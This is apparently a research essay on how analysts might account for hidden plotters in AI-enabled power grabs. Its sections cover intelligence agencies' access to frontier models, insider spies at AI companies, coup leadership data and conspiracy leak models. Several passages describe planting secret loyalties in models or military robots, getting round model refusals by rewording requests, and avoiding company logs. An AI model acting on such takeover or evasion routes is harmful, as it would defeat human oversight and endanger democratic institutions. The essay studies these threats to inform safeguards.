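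An intelligence chief usually owes the job to one politician. Techdirt, an opinionated technology news site, reported that President Trump pressured Tulsi Gabbard out as Director of National Intelligence after she disagreed with him about the threat from Iran. Montesinos shows how a chief can reverse this dependence by collecting material on the politician. J. Edgar Hoover directed the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, and presidents who wanted him gone decided against removing him, partly because of what might be in his files. But neither man could rule in his own name, and Montesinos lost his power within weeks of Fujimori's government starting to fall.

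A lack of troops seems to have mattered most in the failed coups, and AI could do more to remove that obstacle than any other. Kim Jae-gyu had a pistol and a few subordinates. An agency that had secretly gained control of another service's military robots would not need that service's officers to join in. So a low historical rate of intelligence chiefs taking power is weaker evidence about the future than about the past. A low rate for finance ministers, for example, would not have this problem.

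Legislatures are supposed to notice if an intelligence agency exceeds its powers. The US record of the 1970s supports this kind of oversight but also shows the risk of relying on it, because surveillance programs ran for decades before the Senate investigated them. After the New York Times reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church. It found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters between 1953 and 1973, and that the NSA and its predecessors had collected copies of international telegrams from 1945 to 1975. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a court to approve surveillance.

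Those two programmes had lasted 20 and 30 years. A programme with a 2.3% chance of exposure each year has an even chance of lasting 30 years. The 10% detection probability in the earlier example of a secret agency looks high by comparison. The letter and telegram programmes were among the longest-running abuses, so a typical one may be exposed sooner. A coup also needs preparations that are more noticeable than opening mail. On the other hand, the programmes the committee learned about had already left decades of paperwork.

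Permanent committees have since had trouble too. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to computers that Senate staff were using to investigate its interrogation programme. Legislators who discover something may be unable to disclose it. Techdirt describes a short public letter to the CIA's leadership, apparently from Senator Ron Wyden, which reveals only that he has sent a classified letter expressing "deep concerns about CIA activities." A researcher ranking threats can tell from this that someone with clearance is worried, but not which activities prompted the concern.

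### Agencies' access to frontier AI in 2026

Governments are now paying attention to AI, though the commenter thought in 2023 that they weren't. Most of the evidence concerns the NSA. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from public release because it was so good at finding software flaws. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. The NSA's British counterparts said they also had access to Mythos, through the UK's AI Security Institute.

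Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the NSA has used Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that it wanted access to "all the models". He didn't name the companies the NSA was talking to or say whether any had provided an unreleased system.

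Defense One points out that the NSA might use a model through a service the company controls, run a copy inside a government network, or receive a model only to test the security of classified systems. These differences would matter greatly to an agency planning a coup, because a company may be able to see or stop what a customer does on the company's own service but has much less chance of doing so on a classified network. The NSA also has little control over its best model if it can lose access because of a dispute between the White House and a supplier. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that a dispute over export controls in June cut off parts of the agency from a newer version, Mythos 5. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

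As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these arrangements lets the NSA change how a company trains its models. An agency would need that kind of access to plant a secret loyalty, and might have to recruit an employee to get it.

The NSA has gained authority over AI companies as well as access to their products. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials including the NSA's director to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other offices, the director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order forbids turning this into a compulsory licence.

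Officials can assess a company's model even if the company declines to hand it over, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted, and they don't have to tell the company the result. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, observed that a military intelligence official has the power to designate models, rather than a civilian regulator such as the Commerce Department. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that the government had told its civilian testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, outsiders lost the centre as a source on what the models can do in the same period that the NSA gained a secret source.

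In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force that coordinates federal AI policy, which the president calls the "Super Intelligence Force". DiMolfetta (2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*) described the job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for a spy chief. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Two weeks later Gold (2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*) reported that the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

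The appointment gives Clayton more influence over AI companies than the published rankings assume for an intelligence official, but it doesn't amount to an intelligence agency taking over AI policy. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and his office coordinates the agencies but commands no troops. He is also now a visible actor, since reporters cover the task force, and the president can dismiss him. The appointment isn't evidence that he or anyone in the agencies wants to use that influence to seize power. The NSA's interest in models that find software flaws isn't evidence of this either, because an agency responsible for both hacking and network defence would want such models anyway.

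An analyst who ranked the NSA separately could therefore base part of the assessment on public documents. The agency has used at least one model that the public couldn't get, and its director helps decide which models the government examines most closely. The analyst would have to give wide ranges for the agency's other models and the computing power it has to run them, and leave its motive blank. Someone with a security clearance might be able to narrow those ranges.

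## Insiders and foreign agents in AI companies

An intelligence agency may be able to recruit someone who can change how a company trains its models. Organisations seldom learn how many such recruits they failed to notice. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an exception, because historians have since read decoded Soviet messages, notes on KGB files and FBI records.

### Four spies at Los Alamos

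At least four people at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's secret laboratory in New Mexico, passed information to the Soviet Union. All four had left by the end of 1946, before the authorities suspected any of them.

| Spy | Job at Los Alamos | Authorities knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist | By early 1950 | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist | 1950 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist | By 1951 | 1995 |
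| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | 1955 | 2019 |

Decoded Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in 1950. His courier, Harry Gold, then led the FBI to Greenglass. The cables exposed Hall too, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him, and prosecutors couldn't use the cables in court because the codebreaking was secret.

Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced together the fourth case from a few dozen of the tens of thousands of pages that the FBI had released. A lawyer for the American Communist Party wanted news of some friends in Moscow and asked for help from Jack Childs, a party member who was also an FBI informant. In 1955 the lawyer told Childs that one of the friends, Oscar Seborer, had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Seborer had sailed for Europe four years earlier. The FBI also had to limit its inquiries, since too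 many questions would have exposed Childs.

In 1990, only half of the Los Alamos spies now known had been publicly identified. Soon afterwards, memoirs by KGB officers described another spy, "Perseus", who never existed. Klehr and Haynes concluded that Russian intelligence had invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive. Some researchers therefore spent years looking for Perseus while Seborer, one of the unidentified spies, was living in Moscow under the name Smith.

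The Soviet spies at Los Alamos who stayed hidden longest weren't necessarily the most dangerous. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer*, Klaus Fuchs did by far the most damage, and he was among the first to be caught. Seborer stayed hidden much longer, and nobody knows exactly what he handed over. Perhaps valuable sources are easier to find because their handlers send more messages about them.

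### What the decoded cables counted

The US Army began a codebreaking programme in 1943 that was later called Venona. Haynes and Klehr, in *Venona*, count 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States who, according to the decoded messages, had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. American officials knew nearly 200 of them only by cover names, including a Navy captain called "Donald", although historians have since identified some of them.

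The 349 include some people whose covert relationship didn't amount to spying. The count also misses some people who helped, because the codebreakers read only a fraction of the messages. The 1947 message that describes what seems to be Seborer's group wasn't among those they read.

One agent can also make others harder to catch. Haynes and Klehr write that Lauchlin Currie, an assistant to President Roosevelt, warned the KGB that the FBI was investigating Gregory Silvermaster, who ran a spy ring in Washington. Silvermaster escaped detection and carried on. An AI company with a foreign agent on its security staff would have the same problem, and more investigators might not help if the agent could see what they were doing.

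The few officials who knew about Venona told almost nobody. The CIA didn't receive the decoded messages until 1953, and the Army apparently never told President Truman where much of the information in his briefings came from. If the FBI learned of an agent at an AI company in a similar way today, outside analysts might not hear about it for decades.

### How long known spies lasted

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, studied 209 Americans who began spying or committing related offences between 1947 and 2015. The study comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Pentagon set up after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union since the 1960s. The last column below is calculated from Herbig's counts.

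| Began | People | Caught before passing anything | Lasted 5 years or more | Lasted 5 years or more, of those who passed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 9% | 37% | 40% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 39% | 26% | 42% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 28% | 18% | 25% |

Herbig calls the fall from 37% to 18% heartening for counterespionage. The improvement may be real, but these figures can't show how large it is. In the 1980s, the share of long careers fell only because investigators caught more people before they had passed anything. Among those who did pass information, long careers became less common only in the latest group, where they are also hardest to observe because someone who began in 2012 couldn't have lasted five years by 2015. If people had started at a steady rate from 1990 and each had spied for eight years before being caught, about a third of them would still have been undiscovered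 at the end of 2015.

The data also omit spies who were never caught, a limitation Taylor and Snow acknowledge in their similar set of American cases. An earlier study in Herbig's series, quoted by History News Network, adds that classified government records contain more cases than public ones. The true average spying career could be longer or shorter than the average in the data, because the missing cases include both very careful spies and people who passed on one document, lost their nerve and stopped.

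Even a short period of spying could matter in AI. In the latest group, 71% of those who passed information did so for at least a year, and a leading AI company may develop several generations of models in that time.

### Thefts from AI companies

The best-documented case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents covered the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

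According to the indictment, Ding's public pitch in China exposed him in December 2023, about a year and a half after the thefts began. Earlier that month, a Google investigator had asked him about other uploads, and he had said they were a record of his own work. Ding needed publicity to attract investors. Someone stealing for a foreign intelligence service, or altering a model, would have no reason to make a public pitch, so Google might have taken much longer to find out.

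In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He upheld the theft counts, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

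Ding seems mainly to have wanted to get rich from his own company. He did apply to a Shanghai government talent programme, saying he would help China obtain internationally competitive computing power, but an entrepreneur could say that to win official support without being a government agent. China Money Network's October report on American sanctions against Ding's company and its backers mentions the espionage verdict but not the acquittal, so an analyst who relied on it could easily count Ding as a proven case of state espionage.

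The second case concerns a rival company. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok chatbot to use in a new job at OpenAI. It also sued OpenAI. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI for good because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The ruling didn't decide whether Li took the secrets. If he did, it was probably to advance his career, and nothing in the case suggests that he was working for a state.

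There are probably more thefts than court records show, since a company may prefer to dismiss someone quietly. But both of these cases involved copying information rather than changing a model, and there is no sign that either man wanted political power.

### The case for expecting foreign agents

Banerjee, like Davidson and colleagues, expects foreign states to have insiders in the leading AI projects, but neither cites a known case. American prosecutors don't seem to have publicly proved one either, and their most prominent attempt was the espionage charges against Ding.

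The indirect evidence is fairly strong. The Soviet Union had several sources in the Manhattan Project, the most secret American project of the war, even though the two countries were allies. Among Americans who began spying after 1990, Herbig counts 15 attempted or successful transfers of information to China, nine to the Soviet Union or Russia and seven to Cuba. Those governments would presumably like the secrets of leading AI companies, and the companies' employees live and travel far more freely than the staff of wartime Los Alamos, whose mail the Army censored. But many of the Soviet Union's American sources were communists who believed in its cause, and no foreign government seems to have a comparable following among AI engineers today.

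The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence against the presence of a few agents. Suppose an analyst believes there is an 80% chance that a foreign state has had one agent at a leading company for three years, and that the agent had a 10% chance of being publicly exposed each year. After three years without exposure, the estimate should fall only to 74%. If the analyst had been 80% sure of five agents, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure per year, the estimate should fall to 45%. Analysts can therefore reasonably expect some agents, but they need more evidence before concluding that AI companies have many.

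### From access to power

None of the Los Alamos spies gained any power. Fuchs and Greenglass went to prison, and Seborer spent the rest of his life in exile. Their spying benefited Stalin, who by Haynes and Klehr's estimate got an atomic bomb several years sooner than he otherwise would have. The spies knew how the bomb worked, but they had no control over what either government did with it.

An AI company employee who wanted to seize power would face a similar problem. Banerjee thinks an individual researcher would need considerable help from AI to plant a secret loyalty. An ordinary employee can't decide what the company trains next, overrule a suspicious reviewer or persuade an army to buy the finished system. Any change the employee made would also have to survive years of other people's work on later models.

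Insiders can lose their access, too. In a 1947 message, the KGB complained that three of its atomic sources had changed jobs "for reasons beyond their control". It asked its officers in the United States to find out whether one of them, almost certainly Seborer, could return to Los Alamos. Seborer applied for a civilian post there that May but withdrew a month later.

A state can make up for some of these weaknesses by providing the hacking and research support that Davidson and colleagues describe, along with money and a safe place to flee to. It can also recruit another agent if the company catches the first, whereas firing a researcher who is acting alone probably ends the plot.

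A state-backed agent who plants a loyalty to a foreign government gives power to that government's leader, who is already near the top of the published lists as a head of state. An analyst who overlooks the agent may therefore underestimate how well placed that leader is, but hasn't left a contender off the list. This applies less to an employee acting alone, who would be a new contender, though a much weaker one.

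A foreign leader with an agent inside an AI company might not want to use that agent for a coup. Trying to take over a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Using a compromised model to spy, or to disable weapons in a crisis, would be less risky and still offer large benefits. So there could be a high chance that foreign agents are present in AI companies, even if they are unlikely to take part in an AI-enabled coup.

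### How automation would change the insider's role

If access to the best models narrows once AI can do most AI research, as Davidson and colleagues expect, many foreign agents could lose their access by accident. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has recruited three of a company's 1,000 technical staff, and the company then restricts access to 50 of them, chosen at random. The chance that at least one agent would keep access is about 14%.

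But the company would not choose at random whose access to keep, and the foreign service would not choose at random whom to recruit. If the service had recruited three people who each independently had an even chance of keeping their access, the chance that at least one remained would be about 88%. That agent would be more useful than before, because AI could do work that once required a team and fewer colleagues would be around to notice. Agents could also be people who maintain data centres or manage computer accounts, who may keep their access after the company has automated most of the research.

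Insiders would probably be most dangerous during the period when AI can do the difficult technical work but hundreds of employees can still use it freely. Nobody knows how long this period will last. A company that restricts access early could avoid most of this period, but it would concentrate more power in its leaders.

### Checking staff and limiting access

Organisations try to reduce these risks through personnel security, which includes background checks, limits on each person's access, and ways for colleagues to report concerns. In March 1947 Truman ordered security checks on federal employees. The checks raised doubts about Seborer, who had joined a Navy sonar laboratory after the war. In August 1949 the laboratory's commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board overturned the recommendation three weeks later, and the laboratory eventually decided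 he could stay. He moved to a Navy office in Washington, where he was the only person in his unit without a clearance, and resigned in June 1951.

The investigators had found links to communists but no sign of spying. The same kind of evidence would have cast suspicion on many innocent people, so the board had some reason to hesitate. An AI company would face the same difficulty. Suppose it has 2,000 employees, two of whom are foreign agents, and uses a check that catches 80% of agents but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The check would flag about 100 innocent people and one or two agents. The list might help the company decide whom to investigate further, but the company couldn't fairly dismiss everyone on it.

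Checks before hiring also miss people who only later decide to spy. In Herbig's latest group of 67, 59% volunteered to spy, and foreign intelligence services recruited only 16. Money was the most common motive, followed by divided loyalties, and either can develop after someone has been in a job for years. The earlier study that History News Network describes emphasized people who already had clearances more than intensive checks of new applicants.

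Restricting access can protect a company even if it doesn't know who is disloyal. If two people must approve every important change to a model, neither a junior engineer nor the chief executive can make one alone. The rule slows down research, and it fails if the two people are working together or if an executive can grant exceptions. A company might apply it strictly to engineers but waive it for its leaders, which would leave the company vulnerable to its most powerful insiders.

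Internal checks have also not been the main way of finding spies. Venona identified most of the Soviet spies whom American counterintelligence uncovered between 1948 and the mid-1950s, and an informant in the Communist Party led the FBI to Seborer. AI companies can't decode foreign intelligence cables or run informants in Moscow, so they have to rely on warnings from governments, and a government may keep quiet to protect its source. A company could therefore keep employing an agent for years after the FBI learned the agent's name.

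## Covert factions and plotters of low rank

A foreign agent in an AI company has a government's help. Junior army officers have taken over countries without such help, and some secret groups have formed inside governments. Historians know who led most of the coups of the past 75 years, so this record offers a rough test of the published rankings. An analyst who ranked people by visible power would have identified some of those leaders in advance and missed others.

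### Who has led coups

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh sorted coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 by their leaders' rank. Top-rank leaders were usually generals, middle-rank leaders were the majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels who command the fighting units, and bottom-rank leaders were captains and below. In Singh's data, attempts from the top succeeded almost 70% of the time, those from the middle just over 40% and those from the bottom under 30%, according to Hale (2018) in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*. The middle and bottom ranks together led 197 of Singh's 471 attempts, according to Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*.

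Albrecht and colleagues compiled a newer list of 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. They divided the leaders by political position instead of rank, which comes closer to measuring visible power. Their "elite officers" include defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the army, navy or air force, and members of ruling juntas. They call all the others "combat officers", including generals with no share in political power. The numbers of successes in the table are calculated from their percentages.

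| Leader of the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

A list of officers with political power would have left out the leaders of 60% of the coup attempts and 36% of the successful coups. Combat officers haven't become less important over time, and they led 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000.

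The same list would still have ranked individuals well. If a typical country had ten elite officers and 1,000 combat officers who could have led a coup, each elite officer was about 175 times as likely as each combat officer to lead a successful one. The record therefore supports ranking a chief of staff far above any particular major, but not ignoring majors as a group.

These figures probably miss some of the best-hidden plotters. Albrecht and colleagues counted only overt attempts, so abandoned plots don't appear. They also dropped a few reported coups because they couldn't verify who the plotters were. If junior officers abandon a larger share of their plots than generals do, more than 60% of all plots come from the lower ranks, and fewer than 29% of those succeed.

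Singh explains the gap between ranks by treating a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers don't want to fight each other, and each wants to be on the winning side, so plotters win by convincing everyone else that the coup has already succeeded. A chief of staff can do this by issuing orders, while a captain may have to capture a radio station. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that several groups of plotters have held the national broadcaster and still lost.

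Even so, Singh's explanation fits the difference in success rates, and it suggests how AI could change them. Military robots with a secret loyalty wouldn't wait to see who was winning, so a junior plotter who managed to plant that loyalty would avoid the main weakness that has made coups from below fail.

### Leaders few people had heard of

Muammar Gaddafi was a 27-year-old junior officer in the Libyan army's signals corps when he and other young officers overthrew King Idris in September 1969, while the king was abroad. The new rulers didn't publicly name Gaddafi for about a week, and he ruled Libya for 42 years.

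Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant, led the young officers who overthrew General Fred Akuffo's military government in Ghana in June 1979. Nobody listing threats to the government that April would have had much reason to include him. By the end of May he was famous, because the government had put him on public trial for a failed mutiny.

Other plotters of lower rank have used a better-known officer as a figurehead. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led the Egyptian coup of 1952, but General Muhammad Naguib was its public face until Nasser pushed him aside two years later. In Turkey, middle-ranking officers planned the coup of 1960 and recruited four generals at a late stage, as Hale describes. Even someone who learned of either plot shortly before the coup might have named the wrong leader.

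These cases show that an unknown officer can take over a country, but not how often it happens. The 36% figure from Albrecht and colleagues is a better guide to the frequency, though some of the combat officers in their data were well known.

### Propaganda Due

In early 1981, Italian magistrates were investigating Michele Sindona, a banker with Mafia links whose bank had collapsed. The investigation led them to Licio Gelli, a businessman who had volunteered for Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War and later supported Mussolini's last government. On 17 March, police searched his offices in Castiglion Fibocchi, a small town in Tuscany (Bonini and Tobagi, *C'era una volta la P2*, 2021). They found the membership list of Propaganda Due, or P2, a Masonic lodge that Gelli ran in secret.

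The list had 962 names, although some early reports said 953 or 963. Italy On This Day's *Propaganda Due suspects named* (2018) counts 44 members of parliament, including three cabinet ministers, as well as 49 bankers, more than 200 military and police officers, and the heads of all three secret services. The list also included Silvio Berlusconi, who had not yet entered politics. Prime Minister Arnaldo Forlani released the names in May, and his government fell within days. The Christian Science Monitor's *Top Italian military take leave in Masonic scandal* reports that fifteen senior officers went on leave, including the chief of the defence staff.

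Many of these people were visible. An analyst ranking threats to Italian democracy in 1980 could easily have included the chief of the defence staff and the heads of the secret services, but as separate entries. P2 hid the connection between them and the role of the businessman who had brought them together. A ranking of individuals leaves out how much more a general, a spy chief and a newspaper owner can do together than any of them can alone.

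At first nobody could be sure the list was genuine, and Time's *Italy* warned that the affair might be "some monstrous hoax". A parliamentary inquiry under Tina Anselmi decided to treat the list as reliable overall unless other evidence contradicted it. The Communist newspaper l'Unità (1984) printed the text of the inquiry's report shortly before its final approval. According to this text, the domestic secret service found some strange combinations of members but ruled out forgery. That service's chief had been on the list, so it was not an ideal source.

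P2's aims were harder to establish. *Lodge scandal brings down Italian Govt*, a news report from May 1981, carried a description of the lodge as a secret sect that intended to destroy the constitutional order. The inquiry found that P2 often had a decisive influence on national life, but concluded that by the later 1970s the lodge was trying to control Italy's institutions from inside, which would not have required overthrowing them.

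Loggia P2's own programme reads more like a plan to buy influence, as Montesinos later did in Peru, than a plan to use force. Police seized the document, the *Piano di Rinascita Democratica*, from Gelli's daughter in July 1982. It disclaims any intention, even a hidden one, of overthrowing the system. A plotter might write that to mislead readers, but the programme also estimates that 30 to 40 billion lire would be enough for carefully chosen men to take over key positions.

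Not all 962 members were plotters, and many may have known very little about what Gelli was doing. According to l'Unità, some officers told disciplinary hearings that their superiors had hinted they would need to join if they wanted promotion.

The inquiry pictured P2 as a pyramid with Gelli at its tip. It imagined a second, upside-down pyramid above him, made up of unknown people whose purposes he served. Bastianini (1984), in *Relazione di minoranza*, complained of too many diversions in the inquiry's work and titled one chapter "Filling the upper pyramid". Nobody has convincingly identified these people, and they may never have existed.

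Italian courts have not settled the matter either. In 1994 a Rome court acquitted the lodge's leaders of conspiring against the state. More recently, judges in Bologna concluded that Gelli, who died in 2015, helped organise the 1980 bombing of the city's railway station, which killed 85 people. P2 was certainly a covert faction with members in very high places, and its leader seems to have been willing to use terrorism, but whether the lodge as a whole was trying to seize power is much less certain.

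### A false faction and a real plot in Turkey

Turkish officers had forced out several governments since 1960, usually in the name of secularism. Many people therefore found it plausible when prosecutors announced, from 2007 on, that they had discovered Ergenekon, a secret network of officers, journalists and politicians planning to bring down the government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A related case, Sledgehammer, rested mainly on computer files that an anonymous source had given to the newspaper *Taraf*. The files described a coup plan from 2003. A court convicted more than 300 officers in that case in 2012.

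Somebody had forged the files in the Sledgehammer case. Documents supposedly saved in 2003 contained traces of Microsoft Office 2007, and some mentioned organisations that didn't exist until years after the supposed plan. A court acquitted the defendants in 2015, and in 2019 another court found no proof that Ergenekon had existed as an organisation.

Many Turks blamed the prosecutions on followers of Fethullah Gülen, an Islamic cleric living in the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Gülen's movement ran schools and businesses, and its members also worked in the police, the courts and the army. If they were responsible, a covert faction had removed its rivals by accusing them of belonging to an invented one. The convictions also left hundreds of military posts vacant, and officers sympathetic to Gülen probably filled some of them.

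A real coup attempt followed in 2016. According to Hale, an army major who flew helicopters went to the headquarters of the national intelligence agency on the afternoon of 15 July and said a colonel had told him he would be flying that night to seize the agency's director. The agency had received many false reports of coups, so its officers questioned him at length and with some caution. By early evening the army's commanders had ordered a halt to flights and tank movements, and one of them had gone to look at the major's base. He reported nothing unusual.

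The plotters had planned to begin early the next morning, but started that evening when they realised somebody had talked. They kidnapped the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, and bombed parliament, but the team they sent to Erdoğan's holiday hotel arrived well after he had left. Erdoğan appeared on television through a journalist's phone and called people into the streets. By morning most of the plotters had surrendered, and about 250 people had died opposing them.

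Secrecy protected the plotters but also hurt them. They assumed Akar would agree to lead the coup without good evidence that he would, and they couldn't have asked him earlier without risking exposure. Their proclamation on state television came from a "Peace at Home Council" with no named members. Officers who hadn't joined yet couldn't tell who was asking for their support, which is the problem Singh describes.

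Who planned the coup is still disputed. The Turkish government says Gülen ordered it. In Hale's account, Akar's aide said he belonged to Gülen's network, and Akar testified that one of his captors had offered to put him in touch with Gülen. Both men had reasons to shape their stories, since the aide was in custody and Akar needed to show that he had never sympathised with the plotters. The timing also points towards Gülen's followers, because the army was expected to dismiss many officers linked to Gülen that August.

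Gülen denied any part in the coup until his death in 2024. In 2017 a British parliamentary committee accepted that some of his followers had taken part, but found no conclusive evidence that the movement's leaders had directed them. Some analysts think officers with other motives also joined. Turkey's main opposition leader called it a "controlled coup", implying that the government had known about it and let it go ahead. Prosecutors charged 99 of the country's 356 generals and admirals, though Hale cautions that not all of them were necessarily guilty.

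In 2013, anyone who trusted Turkey's court verdicts would have ranked secularist officers among the most likely plotters. Some of those officers were in prison because of forged files, while people who would take part in the 2016 coup attempt were still being promoted. The government did suspect Gülen's followers, and had been purging them from the police and courts since late 2013, but it learned of the plot only a few hours before the coup attempt began.

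### Why secrecy limits size

Each new member gives a plot more skills and access, but is also another person who might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a model of how this risk grows. In a simple form of it, N people know the secret, each of them causes an average of φ leaks a year, and the group has to stay hidden for t years. The expected number of leaks is then Nφt. If leaks happen independently, the chance of at least one is

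1 − exp(−Nφt)

If the leak rate were 1% per person per year (an invented figure), a group of 100 plotters would have an 86% chance of being exposed within two years, compared with 9.5% for a group of five.

Grimes's own equation gives about 72% for the 100 plotters and 9% for the five. It caps expected leaks at one a year, however many people are involved, which lowers its figure for the larger group. Even a million plotters would have a 37% chance of getting through the first year undetected, which seems far too high. The original paper also allowed the chance of exposure to fall as plotters died, even though a leaked secret can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed that error, which didn't affect groups of constant size.

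The leak rate matters much more than these details. Grimes estimated it from three scandals that insiders had exposed: internet surveillance by the NSA, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave annual leak rates of about 0.0004% per person for the first two cases and 0.02% for the FBI. At the FBI rate, 100 plotters would have only a 5% chance of exposure in two years. Grimes's conclusion that large conspiracies soon fail applies to groups of a thousand or more, so it is little evidence that a plot of 100 would fail.

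Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the model's estimates are unreliable. Grimes counted whole workforces as plotters, including all 30,000 NSA staff, although few of them can have known the secret. This makes the exposure rate per person too low. The FBI figure assumes 500 people, but only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 raises the rate to about 0.4%, and the 100 plotters' chance of exposure to about 55%. Grimes also used only secrets that came out, which makes the rate too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

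Hagen also rejects the assumption that one leak is enough. Several people had described the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but they had little effect because they lacked his documents. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their work in medical journals. In Turkey in 2016, the major's warning made the plotters start early but didn't prevent the attempt.

P2 is another check on the 1% rate. If the lodge averaged 500 members over ten years, a leak rate of about 0.014% would have given it an even chance of lasting that long. Many members may have had little to reveal, and those who knew more had careers to protect. A coup plot probably leaks more, because its members face prison or death if it fails and can save themselves by informing on the others. The Turkish major said he had left the plotters' organisation in 2014, yet a colonel still told him about the flight.

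### Replacing accomplices with AI

The leak model gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy plotters would gain if AI replaced human helpers, as Davidson and colleagues warn it could. If five people with AI could do what once took 100, their chance of exposure over two years would be 9.5% instead of 86%. At Grimes's FBI rate, it would fall from 5% to about 0.2%. AI would therefore make the most difference to secrecy if human plotters are bad at keeping secrets, because a plot of 100 people who are good at it is already fairly unlikely to be exposed.

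One reply is that AI systems leave records. A company may log what its staff ask a model to do and how much computing power each job uses. If these logs were as likely to expose the plot as 50 extra human plotters, the five people would face the same risk as a group of 55, and their chance of exposure would rise from 9.5% to 67%. But the logs add no risk if nobody reads them or if the plotters can alter them.

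Models may also refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems doing research be trained to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties or get around security. This differs from relying on human accomplices' consciences because copies of one model tend to behave alike. If each of 100 human recruits independently has a 1% chance of reporting the plot, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If 100 copies of a model all respond in the same way, the chance stays at 1%. A plotter can also reword a request and try it on a fresh copy, whereas a person who has heard the plan will remember it.

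The similarity between copies can work against the plotter too. If a model reliably refuses, every copy will refuse, so the plotter can't look for a more willing one, as they could with human recruits. A group running its own open-weight model would avoid both refusals and company logs, but would have to use a weaker model.

Logs and refusals also restrict an engineer more than a chief executive who can order unmonitored access. In a company that allows such orders, AI would reduce the chief executive's need for accomplices much more than the engineer's.

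## Methods for taking unobserved actors into account

Analysts who accept that some possible plotters are unobserved still have to decide how many there might be, how much probability to assign them, and how to respond. Statisticians and intelligence agencies have methods for similar problems, and researchers who study AI-enabled coups have proposed safeguards that work even if nobody knows who the plotter is.

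### Estimating how many people are on no list

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. The same arithmetic works for people on lists. If one list has n₁ names, another has n₂, and m names are on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose the police have a list of 40 people involved in some secret activity, a charity has a list of 30, and six people are on both. The police have found six of the charity's 30 people, or 20%. If their 40 people are also 20% of everyone involved, the total is 200. The two lists name 64 different people, so the other 136 are on neither.

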